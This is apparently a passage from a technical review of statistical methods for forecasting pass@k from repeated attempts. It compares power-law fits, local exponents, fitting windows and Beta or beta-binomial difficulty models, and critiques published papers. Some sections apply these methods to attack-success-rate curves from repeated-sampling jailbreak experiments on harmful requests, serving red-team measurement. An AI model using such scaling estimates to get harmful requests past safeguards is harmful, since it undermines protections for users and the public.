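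The main choice is whether to resample attempts or problems. Resampling only the attempts within each problem shows how much the result would change if the evaluator ran the same benchmark again. Resampling whole problems shows how much it would change with other problems of the same kind, and also captures the noise from the attempts. In the four-point fit on the invented benchmark, the exponent has a standard deviation of 0.029 if the problems stay fixed and 0.042 if they are a random sample from a larger population.

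Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the difference with simulated data for pass@1. They drew 20 tasks with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and simulated 20 attempts on each. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 0.025. Grouping the attempts by task gave the same average pass rate but a standard error of 0.073, about 2.9 times as large.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) computes the error bars on its pass@k curves from the spread of the estimates across problems. The paper describes them as variation across problems and not across repeated generations, but they include both, because each problem's estimate has noise from its own attempts. For the same reason, an evaluator who resamples problems would count the attempt noise twice by also resampling the attempts within them. These error bars apply to one k at a time,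 so they don't give the standard error of a fitted slope, which requires refitting the line to each resample of the problems.

Redrawing attempts also treats a problem with no observed successes as impossible, as the shuffling by Hughes and colleagues did. Drawing with replacement has the further drawback of lowering the curve near k = n. For a problem with one success in 100 attempts, the standard estimate of pass@100 is 1, but the resampled estimates average 0.634 because 37% of the resamples miss the success.

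Resampling problems with replacement works poorly if a few hard problems determine the end of the curve. Any given problem is missing from about 37% of the resamples, and no resample contains a problem harder than the hardest one in the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu add that the calculation assumes tasks are drawn independently from a common population, which may not hold if the benchmark's designers chose them deliberately or if some tasks are related.

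Resampling also measures only scatter, not bias, so the interval can be narrow but wrong if the true curve bends beyond the fitting window. More attempts per problem won't remove all of the scatter. In the four-point example, the exponent's standard deviation would still be 0.031 with unlimited attempts, because the evaluator would know the exact difficulty of only those 127 problems.

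## Why the early part of the curve gives the wrong exponent

A power law has the same slope everywhere on log-log axes, but a real benchmark's curve usually gets steeper or flatter as k grows. A line fitted to the first hundred attempts extends the slope over that range, which may be quite wrong for k = 10,000. This error is a bias, so testing more problems doesn't remove it.

### The local exponent

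The local exponent b(k) is the steepness of the true failure curve at one particular k:

b(k) = −d log F(k) / d log k.

If b(k) is 0.5, making 1% more attempts reduces F(k) by about 0.5%. When F(k) follows an exact power law, b(k) is the same at every k.

F(k) is the average of (1 − p_i)^k over the problems, and differentiating it shows what the local exponent depends on:

b(k) ≈ k × (average p_i of the problems still unsolved after k attempts).

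This holds when those p_i are small; the exact formula has −log(1 − p_i) in place of p_i. As k grows, the easier problems drop out and the average p_i of the rest falls. The curve follows a power law only if that average falls in proportion to 1/k. It gets steeper if the average falls more slowly than that and flattens if it falls faster.

When the difficulty distribution is Beta(α, β), the local exponent is approximately

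b(k) ≈ α·k / (k + β + (α − 1)/2).

Unless β is very small, the curve's local exponent starts near zero and climbs toward α, the limiting exponent in the left-tail theorem. It reaches half of α when k is about β and 90% of α when k is about nine times β. Levi fitted Beta curves to published pass@k data and typically found values equivalent to α = 0.35 and β between 2 and 20. The exponent reaches 90% of its limit after about 15 attempts if β = 2 and after about 180 if β = 20.

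The exponent settles at a larger k if even the easiest problems are hard. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of their difficulty distributions had a small maximum, such as 0.01 or 0.1, and that they needed an extra scale parameter to fit them. With a maximum of 0.01, k has to be roughly a hundred times larger before the exponent settles than with a maximum of 1. For example, if the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b(k) is exactly k/(k + 1), or 0.99 at k = 100. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, b(k) is 0.05 at k = 10 and 0.42 at k = 100, although its limit is still 1.

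The negative log pass rate, L, has a local exponent of b(k)·F(k) / (pass@k · L). This exponent is always larger than b(k), and the two converge as F(k) approaches zero. It also can't exceed 1/L, because pass@k never grows faster than in proportion to k. At a pass rate of 1%, L is 4.6, so the exponent is at most 0.22. The exponent is close to this bound whenever k is too small for the model to have solved even the easiest problems reliably. In that range, it depends on the pass rate and hardly at all on the hardest problems, which determine the forecast at large k.

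### A line that is too shallow

Suppose difficulty is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that F(k) = 1/(k + 1). An evaluator who knew this curve exactly up to k = 10 might draw a line through the points at k = 1 and k = 10 and extend it to k = 1,000.

On the negative log pass rate, the two points are 0.693 and 0.0953. The line through them has a slope of 0.86, while the true exponent approaches 1. At k = 1,000 the line gives 0.00180 instead of the true 0.00100, overstating the remaining failures by a factor of 1.8. On F(k), the two points are 0.5 and 0.0909, and the line through them has a slope of 0.74. It gives 0.0030 at k = 1,000, which is too high by a factor of 3.0.

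Using the negative log pass rate offsets part of the error here because it raises the first point more than the second, which makes the line steeper. The error still grows the further the line is extended, and at k = 10,000 even this line overstates failure by a factor of 2.5.

These errors look small as pass rates (99.8% instead of 99.9%) because the uniform benchmark is easy. They are much more visible when all the problems are hard. With the p_i spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, the true pass@k is 4.9% at k = 10, 36.9% at k = 100 and 90.0% at k = 1,000. Extending a line through the first two points gives a forecast for k = 1,000 of 72% if the line is fitted to the negative log pass rate, and 58% if it is fitted to F(k).

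The underestimates that Hughes and colleagues found for models with high final attack success rates have the same sign as these errors.

### A line that is too steep

Kazdan and colleagues warn of the opposite error. They consider a failure curve with two terms,

F(k) = A/k^α + B/k^β,

where A is much larger than B, but α is larger than β. (These α and β are simply two exponents, not the parameters of a Beta distribution.) At small k the first term makes up nearly all of F(k). It also shrinks faster, so at large k only the second term matters. Least squares on the early part of the curve therefore finds the exponent of the wrong term.

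To put numbers on this, take F(k) = 0.5/k + 0.02/k^0.2.

| k | First term | Second term | F(k) | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.520 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0126 | 0.0626 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0080 | 0.0130 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.21 |

The local exponent is the average of 1 and 0.2, weighted by each term's share of F(k). The two terms are equal at about k = 56. A power law through F(k) at k = 1 and k = 10 has an exponent of 0.92 and predicts 0.00011 at k = 10,000. The true value is 0.0032, so the fit understates the remaining failures by a factor of about 29.

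Fitting the negative log pass rate at the same two points gives a forecast that is 73 times too low. The transformation again makes the early line steeper. That improved the forecast when the line was too shallow, but it makes the forecast worse here, so neither scale is safer in general.

No benchmark can follow this formula exactly from k = 1, because F(2) can never be less than the square of F(1), and the formula gives 0.267 for F(2) when the square of F(1) is 0.270. But realistic benchmarks can produce the same error. Suppose the pass rates of 95% of the problems are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and those of the other 5% follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 1, which puts many of them very close to zero. The line fitted to F(k) through k = 1 and k = 10 then understates failure at k = 10,000 by a factor of 5.8, and the line fitted to the negative log pass rate understates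 it by a factor of 13.

### Which difficulty distributions cause which error

The sign of the error depends on how quickly problems become rarer as p approaches 0. The problems still unsolved after k attempts are roughly those with p_i below 1/k, so the local exponent measures how fast the share of such problems falls as k grows.

A line fitted to the early part of the curve is too shallow when the difficulty distribution has one broad group of problems and few that are much harder. At first the model solves only the easiest problems in the group, so F(k) hardly moves. Once k is large enough for the model to solve problems of middling difficulty, it solves many more over a short range of k, and the curve steepens. The Beta distribution behaves this way unless β < (1 − α)/2. When β is that small, the model solves many of the problems on almost every attempt, and the exponent falls toward α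 instead of rising.

The line is too steep only when there is a large easier group and a smaller, much harder one. F(k) drops quickly as the model succeeds on the easier group, then flattens because the remaining problems need far more attempts. A benchmark of routine exercises and a few research-level questions could produce this curve, as could a set of harmful requests if the model readily answers most of them.

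If even the easier group is hard for the model, the curve starts shallow, steepens as the model solves that group, and then flattens again. The same curve can therefore give an exponent that is too low or too high, depending on where the fitting window lies.

The regression formula that Kazdan and colleagues print treats pass@k itself as a power of k, which introduces a separate bias. On log-log axes, the slope of pass@k is close to 1 when success is rare and must fall to zero as pass@k approaches its maximum. A line fitted to the early points therefore overestimates pass@k at larger k, which is consistent with the forecasts above 100% that they report.

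### Curves that never settle on a useful exponent

In the examples so far, a late enough fitting window would have found the right exponent. Some curves have no such window.

If some problems are impossible for the model, F(k) levels off at the share of impossible problems and the local exponent falls to zero. Kazdan and colleagues use an extreme case to test sampling strategies, with half the problems at p = 0.3 and half at p = 0. The true pass@k is 15% at k = 1 and 48.6% at k = 10, then approaches 50%. A power law through the points at k = 1 and k = 10 forecasts a pass@1,000 of 81% if fitted to F(k) and 90% if fitted to the negative log pass rate. No positive exponent would be right here, because it would make the forecast approach 100% as k grows.

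A finite benchmark with no impossible problems ends instead in an exponential decline, where b(k) grows in proportion to k. In the invented benchmark of 127 problems, whose hardest problem has p = 0.0000001, this decline comes very late. The exponent averages between 0.30 and 0.35 over each tenfold range from k = 10 to k = 100,000, then rises to 0.42, 0.65 and 3.9 over the next three tenfold ranges.

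The failure curve can depart from a power law with little warning in the early data. If the per-attempt success probabilities p_i are spread evenly between 0.001 and 1, the failure curve is 0.999^k / (k + 1). Its local exponent is 1.09 at k = 100, close to the 0.99 for a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but it rises to 2.0 at k = 1,000 and 11 at k = 10,000. An evaluator with 100 attempts per problem would see almost no sign of the difference.

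The attack-success curve for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had no left tail of very hard requests, is a real example of such a decline. A line fitted to the early part of this kind of curve would wrongly predict that some requests remain "safe".

When difficulty is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of p_i follows a normal distribution, the curve bends slowly and never becomes straight. The density of p_i falls faster than any power of p near p = 0, so the left-tail theorem doesn't apply for any exponent. If the median p_i is 0.001 and the standard deviation is a factor of ten, about two-thirds of problems lie between 0.0001 and 0.01. The exponent of F(k) then averages 0.10 between k = 10 and k = 100, 0.25 between 100 and 1,000, 0.49 between 1,000 and 10,000, and 0.80 between 10,000 and 100,000. Over any single tenfold range the curve looks fairly straight, especially when plotted as the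 negative log pass rate, for which the four averages are 0.29, 0.41, 0.57 and 0.82.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports this kind of drifting exponent in attack-success curves and finds that the exponential decline at large k is consistent with the finite number of requests tested.

### Choosing the fitting window

Evaluators can leave out the early part of the curve, since it is often misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues defend a similar practice in research on training, where analysts often drop the smallest models before fitting a power law. They argue that other terms may obscure the leading term until the scale is large enough.

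In the uniform example, fitting the line at larger k greatly reduces the error. On the negative log pass rate, a line through k = 1 and k = 10 overstates failure at k = 1,000 by 80%, while a line through k = 10 and k = 100 overstates it by only about 4%. On F(k), the same change reduces the error from 200% to 8%.

Fitting the late part of the curve increases variance, because few problems are still unsolved at the end of the window. Suppose the benchmark has 128 problems and the evaluator makes n = 100 attempts on each. The estimate of F(100) is then the share of problems with no successes. On average there are 128/101, or about 1.3, such problems. If each experiment draws new problems, this number varies between experiments as follows.

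| Problems with no success | Chance | Forecast of failure at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | undefined |
| 1 | 36% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.26% |
| 3 or more | 13% | 0.59% or more |

The forecasts use the negative log pass rate and hold the point at k = 10 at its true value. The true failure rate is 0.10%. In 28% of experiments the model solves every problem at least once, so the estimated pass@100 is exactly 1 and its negative log is zero, which has no logarithm. Dropping those experiments would bias the rest, because they have the fewest hard problems. In the other experiments, a single additional unsolved problem can quadruple the forecast.

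The early window isn't very precise either. With the same 128 problems and 100 attempts, a forecast from k = 1 and k = 10 has, besides its bias, a typical random error of a factor of roughly 1.7 in either direction. For the late window the factor is roughly 2.4, counting only experiments in which the forecast exists.

Ending the window well below n is a useful compromise between bias and variance. With 100 attempts, the standard estimate of F(50) counts problems with a few successes as well as those with none. A problem with one success contributes 0.5. In the uniform example, ending at k = 50 instead of k = 100 cuts the relative standard deviation of the last point from 88% to 51%, and the estimate is practically never zero. A line through k = 5 and k = 50 overstates failure at k = 1,000 by 10%, a modest increase in bias.

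Using more problems makes a fit to the late part of the curve more precise, and making more attempts per problem lets the evaluator fit at larger k. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that power-law fitting might be more viable for developers who can collect far more samples than they could. But even with 10,000 attempts on each of 20 problems, only a handful of hard problems would determine the end of the fitted line.

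### Checks for curvature

The most direct check is to calculate the slope separately for each part of the curve. Between two values k₁ and k₂, the average exponent of F(k) is

log(F(k₁) / F(k₂)) / log(k₂ / k₁).

The table gives these slopes for the examples above, without sampling noise.

| Curve | k = 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
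| Uniform from 0 to 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Two-term curve | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| Half the problems impossible | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Log-normal | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.49 | none |
| Invented benchmark of 127 problems | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | none |

On most of these curves, an evaluator with 100 attempts per problem would see two clearly different slopes and could tell that a single line doesn't fit. The line will probably overstate later failures if the slopes rise with k and understate them if the slopes fall.

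Slopes estimated from real data are noisy, so the evaluator needs a standard error for the difference between them, which can be estimated by resampling whole problems. On the invented benchmark, the exponent fitted between k = 10 and k = 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.03 to 0.04, so a change from 0.30 to 0.31 would be too small to detect.

The forecast depends on which window of k the line is fitted to. In the log-normal example, a line through the negative log pass rate at k = 10 and k = 100 forecasts a pass@10,000 of 70%. Moving the window to k = 100 and k = 1,000 raises the forecast to 81%, still below the true value of 87%. If the forecast keeps moving in one direction as the window moves right, the true value probably lies further in that direction.

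The evaluator can also hold back the end of the measured curve and forecast it from the earlier part. In the uniform example, the line through k = 1 and k = 10 overstates the negative log pass rate at k = 100 by 32%. An error that large at one factor of ten beyond the fitted points is a strong reason not to extend the line by two or three factors of ten.

A third check is the sign of each residual, the measured point minus the fitted line. A least-squares line through F(k) for the uniform distribution at k = 1, 10 and 100 has a high R² (0.994), but the points lie 8% below the line at both ends and 19% above it in the middle, which means the curve is steepening. The two-term curve is flattening, so its points lie 9% above the line at both ends and 17% below it in the middle.

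With many closely spaced points, long runs of residuals with the same sign are weak evidence of curvature by themselves, because correlated sampling noise can produce them even when the true curve is straight. Resampling the problems shows whether the pattern is larger than noise would explain.

These checks can only find a bend inside the measured range. At n = 100, they would give almost the same results for the uniform distribution that starts at p = 0.001 as for the ordinary one, even though the former's failure rate at k = 10,000 is thousands of times lower.

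### Curved formulas

If the checks show a bend, the evaluator can fit a formula that bends. The simplest is a parabola on log-log axes, which adds a term in the square of log(k) to the straight line. Its local exponent changes by the same amount with every tenfold increase in k, without limit.

For the two-term curve, a parabola initially extrapolates much better than a straight line. A parabola through F(k) at k = 1, 10 and 100 understates failure at k = 10,000 by 12%, while a straight line through the last two points understates it by a factor of 5.8. By k = 100,000, however, the parabola has turned upward, which is impossible because failure cannot increase with more attempts.

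For the uniform distribution, the parabola is worse than the straight line through k = 10 and k = 100. The parabola continues a bend that has almost ended, so it understates the failure rate by 35% at k = 1,000 and by a factor of four at k = 10,000. The line overstates it by only 8% and 17%.

The parabola also magnifies noise more than the straight line through the last two points does. It multiplies an error in the logarithm of the last measured point by three in the forecast for k = 1,000 and by six in the forecast for k = 10,000, while the line multiplies it by two and three. Since the last point is usually the noisiest, the parabola's extra parameter can easily add more error from variance than it removes from bias.

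The two-term formula has four parameters and always falls with k if they are all positive. But in the example above, the second term accounts for only 4% of F(k) at k = 1 and 20% at k = 10. An evaluator would have to estimate the second term's exponent from a small contribution to a noisy curve, and the forecast at large k depends almost entirely on that exponent.

The Beta curve has only two parameters, like a power law, and gives a valid failure rate at every k. But unless β is very small, its exponent can only rise toward a limit, so it doesn't suit curves that flatten. Levi's ceiling factor adds a third parameter that lets pass@k level off below 100%.

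A pass rate that levels off below 100% can look the same as a slow power law over a wide range of k. For example, the failure rates 0.8·k^(−0.1) and 0.2 + 0.641·k^(−0.168) differ by less than one percentage point everywhere between k = 10 and k = 1,000. The first implies a pass rate of 80% after a million attempts and approaches 100% eventually, while the second gives 74% and never exceeds 80%.

Levi also fits the same published data with a formula built on a different assumption. It gives all problems the same failure probability q but makes successive attempts count for less and less, so that k attempts are worth only

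H = 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ)

independent ones. Apart from the ceiling factor, the failure rate is q^H. He reports that both formulas capture the measured curves well. Their behaviour beyond the data can be completely different, because the Beta curve always ends as a power law, while the second formula does so only if κ is exactly 1. With κ below 1 its failure rate falls faster than any power law, and with κ above 1 it levels off.

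## Forecasting from the difficulty of the problems instead

The straight lines and curved formulas above each describe the shape of the pass@k curve. An evaluator can instead estimate how difficulty is distributed across the problems and calculate pass@k from that distribution at any k.

### From success counts to a forecast

The data are the same n attempts on each of m problems. The evaluator counts the successes on each problem, chooses a family of distributions (usually the Beta), and finds the member of that family that fits the counts best. If its density is f(p), the forecast is

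pass@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp,

with p running from 0 to 1. For a Beta distribution the integral has the exact value B(α, β+k) / B(α, β).

Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts on each of 110 problems and finds ten problems with each number of successes from 0 to 10. A uniform difficulty distribution makes all eleven counts equally likely, so the best-fitting Beta distribution has α = β = 1. This fit gives a failure rate of 1/1,001, or 0.10%, at k = 1,000, which is correct if difficulty is uniform. The lines through the exact curve at k = 1 and k = 10 gave 0.18% and 0.30%.

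The forecast avoids two sources of error that distort a fitted line. Each problem enters the fit once, as a single count, so the evaluator never treats one set of attempts as dozens of separate data points. The curve's early bend doesn't distort the forecast either, because the Beta formula holds at every k, including where the curve bends.

This removes bias but not necessarily scatter. Even if the evaluator knew every p_i exactly for 128 problems drawn from the uniform distribution, the fitted Beta's forecast of failure at k = 1,000 would still have a typical random error of a factor of about 2 in either direction, because another 128 problems would give a different α. With 100 attempts per problem, the fitted lines had typical random errors of a factor of roughly 1.7 for the early window and 2.4 for the late one.

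### What the evaluator has to assume

In exchange, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the whole difficulty distribution. A problem with p_i far below 1/n almost always produces zero successes, whatever its exact difficulty. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how many such problems there are, and how hard they are, largely from the pattern among the easier ones. If the hardest problems don't continue that pattern, the forecast will be wrong.

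The earlier two-group benchmark, where 5% of the problems come from a much harder group, shows how wrong a forecast from a single fitted Beta distribution can be. Given unlimited problems and attempts, the best-fitting Beta has α of about 0.77 and β of about 0.88. At k = 10,000 it predicts a failure rate of 0.07%, but the true rate is 0.74%, about 11 times higher. The lines through k = 1 and k = 10 were too low by factors of 5.8 and 13, so the distribution-based forecast is no safer here.

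More attempts would not correct it either. Kazdan and colleagues show that as the number of attempts grows, their forecast converges to the pass@k of the best-fitting Beta distribution, which they note may differ from the true pass@k. With 10,000 attempts per problem, an evaluator could get pass@10,000 from the standard estimate, but the fitted Beta would still give the wrong answer.

A Beta distribution also assumes that no problem has p exactly 0, so its forecast always approaches 100% given enough attempts. On a simulated benchmark where half the problems are impossible, Kazdan and colleagues found that their method overestimated pass@1,000 when every problem got the same number of attempts. They also tried adding a separate group of impossible problems to the model. A Beta forecast can also be too low. If no problem is harder than p = 0.001, a Beta fitted to 100 attempts per problem will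 usually predict harder problems that don't exist.

Like the standard estimate, the method also relies on independent attempts with a fixed p_i.

### Two ways to fit the distribution

Fitting a Beta density to the problems' observed success rates, s/n, fails when any problem has no successes. With α below 1, the density is infinite at p = 0, so a single such problem makes the likelihood infinite.

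Schaeffer and colleagues get around this by sorting the observed rates into bins. They can't tell how hard a problem with no successes is, so they put all such problems in the bin from 0 to 1/n. They then choose the parameters that make the observed bin counts most likely.

Their extra scale parameter, c, is the maximum success probability, where the fitted distribution ends. According to Kazdan and colleagues, the estimate of c is the highest observed success rate times (n + 1)/n. If 9 of 100 attempts at the easiest problem succeed, n is 100 and the estimate is 0.0909. Kazdan and colleagues object that this formula resembles one for the uniform distribution but lacks the same justification for a scaled Beta.

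Schaeffer and colleagues use either a scaled Beta or a scaled Kumaraswamy distribution. The Kumaraswamy is a similar two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1, with density

α·β·p^(α−1)·(1 − p^α)^(β−1).

The share of problems below any x is 1 − (1 − x^α)^β, so the expected number of problems in a bin is easy to calculate. As with the Beta, the limiting exponent of the failure curve is α.

When n is large, the share of problems with no successes in n attempts is a reasonable approximation of the share whose success probability p is below 1/n. If the share with p below x behaves like C·x^b near zero, the expected share with no successes is Γ(b+1) times the share with p below 1/n, and that factor is between 0.89 and 1 for b between 0 and 1. The approximation is worse when n is small. A problem with p = 0.1 isn't especially hard, but it has no successes in four attempts 66% of the time.

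Kazdan and colleagues do without bins and work with the counts directly. In their beta-binomial model, the chance of s successes in n attempts is

C(n, s) · B(s+α, n−s+β) / B(α, β).

They multiply these chances over all the problems and choose the α and β that make the product largest. A problem with no successes needs no special treatment, because its term is B(α, n+β) / B(α, β), which is the model's failure rate F(n). The formula also allows a different n for each problem, so an evaluator can make more attempts on the hard ones.

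They derived a version with the maximum c as a third parameter but found that it didn't improve predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues also give a count-based likelihood for the scaled Beta in an appendix, though they describe their estimator in terms of bins.

Kazdan and colleagues credit their method's accuracy partly to the beta-binomial being an exponential family, for which they say maximum likelihood is unbiased. But the beta-binomial with unknown α and β is not an exponential family, and maximum-likelihood estimates can be biased in small samples even for exponential families. The better argument for their method is that it uses the actual probability of each count, including zero.

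### Simulated tests of the exponent

Schaeffer and colleagues tested which method best recovers the true exponent, b, using data simulated from four scaled Beta distributions. All four had α = 0.15, with β of 3.5 or 5 and a maximum of 0.1 or 0.8. They simulated 64 or 128 problems with roughly 100 to 10,000 attempts each. They then estimated the exponent with a least-squares line through the negative log pass rate, a binned Beta fit and a binned Kumaraswamy fit, and scored each by its relative error, |estimate − b| / b.

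The distribution-based estimates had about one-tenth the relative error of least squares, and they reached the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts.

Most of this advantage probably comes from the bend in the curve. The table gives exact values, without sampling noise, for the distribution with β = 3.5 and a maximum of 0.1.

| k | pass@k | Negative log pass rate | Average exponent since the previous row |
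|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 5.49 | |
| 10 | 3.7% | 3.30 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 19.1% | 1.66 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 40.9% | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 58.0% | 0.54 | 0.22 |

The limiting exponent is 0.15, but the curve is steeper than that over every tenfold range in the table. Its exponent averages 0.26 between k = 1 and k = 100, and 0.25 between k = 1 and k = 10,000. A line fitted over either range would be about 70% too steep, so using a hundred times as many attempts would barely help. This would explain why the saving in attempts looks so large.

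A line with the wrong exponent can forecast pass@k better than one with the correct limiting exponent. In this example, the line through k = 100 and k = 1,000 has an exponent of 0.27, nearly twice the limiting value. It forecasts a pass@10,000 of 61.7%, which is 3.7 points too high. A line that starts from the same point at k = 1,000 but has the limiting exponent forecasts 53.1%, which is 4.9 points too low. The line with the limiting exponent is more accurate only at larger k. At a million attempts, where the true pass rate is 78.9%, it forecasts 72.8%, while the first line forecasts 86.8%.

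A distribution-based forecast would avoid both errors if the fitted distribution were right, because it uses the whole curve and not just its limiting slope. But Schaeffer and colleagues didn't score forecasts of pass@k in this test, so we can't tell from it how much more accurate those forecasts would be.

The test is also narrow. The true exponent was always 0.15, lower than any that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to real models. They did test the effect of choosing the wrong family, by fitting Kumaraswamy distributions to data drawn from Beta distributions, and they report that their method "performs well even under distributional mismatch". But both families have a density that behaves like p^(α−1) near zero, so even the wrong family had the right kind of left tail. The test includes nothing like the two-group benchmark, which is a harder case.

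They also compared the exponents on real data, using every available attempt. The exponents from least squares and from a scaled Kumaraswamy distribution agreed closely for the Pythia models on MATH, but less closely for the attack-success data. They suspect this is because attempts on each request stopped at the first success, and they suggest modeling the number of failures before that success instead.

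The meaning of the agreement depends on how they got the second exponent. They say it comes directly from the fitted distribution, which would make it α. But their diagram of the method shows them calculating pass@k from the distribution and then fitting a line to the result. In the simulated example, α and the slope of such a line differ by about 70%, so a close match seems more likely to come from the second procedure. If so, the agreement shows that the distribution reproduces the measured curve, but not that it would predict the curve beyond the data.

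### Simulated tests of pass@k

Kazdan and colleagues compared the two distribution-based methods. They first drew success probabilities for 10,000 problems from a uniform distribution and simulated 100 attempts on each problem. The binned fit put too much weight on the left tail, overstating the share of very hard problems. The beta-binomial fit was much closer to uniform.

They then forecast pass@1,000 from four attempts at each of 64 problems, 256 in total. The mean squared error was 0.000017 for the beta-binomial fit and 0.030 for the binned fit. The square roots of these give typical errors of about 0.4 and 17 percentage points.

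Kazdan and colleagues blame the unequal widths of the bins, but the binning of problems with no successes may be the more specific cause. With four attempts per problem and uniform difficulty, a fifth of the problems have no successes on average. A lowest bin from 0 to 1/4 would be about right for them, since a quarter of all problems should fall in that range. But Kazdan and colleagues describe logarithmically spaced bins, and the lowest could be far narrower. If it ended at 0.001, a distribution that matched the bin counts would have a fifth of its problems below 0.001. Those problems alone would give a failure rate of at least 7% at k = 1,000, when the true rate is 0.1%. An error of 17 points is close to what we would expect if the fit treated every problem with no successes as nearly impossible.

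If this is the reason, the result is evidence against using narrow bins with very few attempts. It is weaker evidence against bins that match the sampling resolution 1/n, which Schaeffer and colleagues describe using.

The beta-binomial result is also less impressive than it looks, because almost every problem in this test is solvable within 1,000 attempts. Always forecasting 100%, regardless of the data, would give a mean squared error of about 0.000001 against the true rate for the uniform distribution, or 0.000009 against the true rate for the particular 64 problems. Both are lower than the beta-binomial's 0.000017. Its typical error of 0.4 points is small for a pass-rate forecast but about four times the true failure rate, which makes it a poor estimate of how many problems would remain unsolved.

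In an appendix, Kazdan and colleagues also report a harder test with 32 settings. They drew success probabilities from a Beta or Kumaraswamy distribution with a first parameter of 0.15 or 0.4 and a second of 3.5 or 5, then multiplied them by 0.1 or 0.8. They tested each combination with 64 problems and with 128. They ran every setting with 30 random seeds and plotted the error at k = 1,000 for both methods, with attempts either spread equally or concentrated on hard problems.

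In the Beta settings, the true pass@1,000 ranges from about 37% to 89%, so always forecasting 100% would do badly. The beta-binomial model is also at a disadvantage because it has no parameter for the maximum success probability, so it never has exactly the right shape. However, as in the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, every true distribution has the kind of left tail that a Beta can produce.

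Kazdan and colleagues compare the two distribution-based methods in simulations that don't include a fitted line. These simulations can show which way of fitting the distribution is better, but not whether either one forecasts pass@k better than regression. Schaeffer and colleagues do include a fitted line in their simulations, but they score only its exponent.

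## Tests against models sampled thousands of times per problem

Nobody knows the true difficulty distribution of a real benchmark, but an evaluator can check a forecast by making thousands of attempts on each problem. Kazdan and colleagues tested a regression line, the binned Beta fit and their own beta-binomial fit this way, using existing records of up to 10,000 attempts per problem from Brown and colleagues and from Hughes and colleagues. They fitted each method to a small part of the records and compared its forecasts with pass@k computed from the full records.

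### Forecasts checked against 10,000 attempts

The records cover three to six models on each of CodeContests, MATH and a set of harmful requests. In the main comparison, each method had 10,000 attempts in total, or about 78 per problem on a benchmark of 128 problems.

The beta-binomial forecasts were the closest to the measured curves on all three. Regression often predicted pass rates above 100%, and the binned fit was consistently too low at large k. For some models, the beta-binomial method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', which means its typical error was less than a third as large.

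It is less clear whether the binned fit or regression did worse. Kazdan and colleagues computed the regression errors from forecasts capped at 100%, but they rank the binned fit above uncapped regression. The cap helps regression most when the true pass rate is high. A forecast lowered to 100% is two points off if the true rate is 98%, but 60 points off if it is 40%.

The descriptions of the data also conflict in places:

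- The number of problems per benchmark is 100 to 200 in the main text and 128 in an appendix. The larger range is probably right, since other papers that use these records count 128 MATH problems, 140 CodeContests problems and 159 harmful requests.
- The forecasts run from k = 10 to 1,000 in one place and from 100 to 10,000 in another.
- The smallest total budget is ten attempts, which is less than one per problem, although the stated aim was to use at least one.
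- The harmful requests have the name AdvBench, but the credit goes to Hughes and colleagues, whose requests come from a different collection, HarmBench.

A more serious problem is that Hughes and colleagues stopped work on each request at the first success, so only requests that the model never answered have all 10,000 verdicts. Kazdan and colleagues shuffled the attempts within each problem, and shuffling such runs inflates the early part of the curve. If they used these runs as they were, the inflation affects both the forecasts and the "true" rates used to score them. The test on harmful requests would then show which method best continues a shuffled curve, not how well any of them predicts the real attack success rate. This doesn't affect the results for MATH and CodeContests.

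### How much the regression formula matters

In the printed regression formula, pass@k is a power of k, whereas Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the negative log of the pass rate.

The difference is large on the simulated benchmark from the previous section, where the p_i follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.15 and β = 3.5, scaled to a maximum of 0.1. The table shows extrapolations from three curves that pass through the exact pass rates at k = 10 (3.7%) and k = 100 (19.1%).

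| Curve | Forecast at k = 1,000 | Forecast at k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k = c·k^d (as printed) | 98.6% | 509%, lowered to 100% |
| −log(pass@k) = a·k^(−b) | 43.5% | 65.9% |
| Failure curve of a Beta distribution | 42.4% | 60.8% |
| True value | 40.9% | 58.0% |

At k = 1,000, the printed formula is 58 points too high and the power law for the negative log pass rate is 2.6 points too high, so the printed formula's squared error is almost 500 times larger. The choice of formula could therefore produce a much larger difference than the tenfold one that Kazdan and colleagues found.

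The Beta curve is still the most accurate of the three. At k = 1,000 its error is 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 for the power law for the negative log pass rate. At k = 10,000 the errors are 2.8 and 7.9 points. But the example has no sampling noise, and it favours the Beta curve because the true distribution has a left tail that a Beta can reproduce.

The fitting window also hurt regression. Kazdan and colleagues fitted the line from k = 1 upward, so it included the early part of the curve, where the slope is often wrong. Four attempts per problem give only four points to fit, all within a factor of four in k, and one attempt gives a single point.

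### Extra attempts on hard problems

The methods also differed in how attempts were divided among problems. Regression and the binned fit used the same number of attempts on every problem. For the beta-binomial method, Kazdan and colleagues allocated attempts adaptively, giving each new one to the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts.

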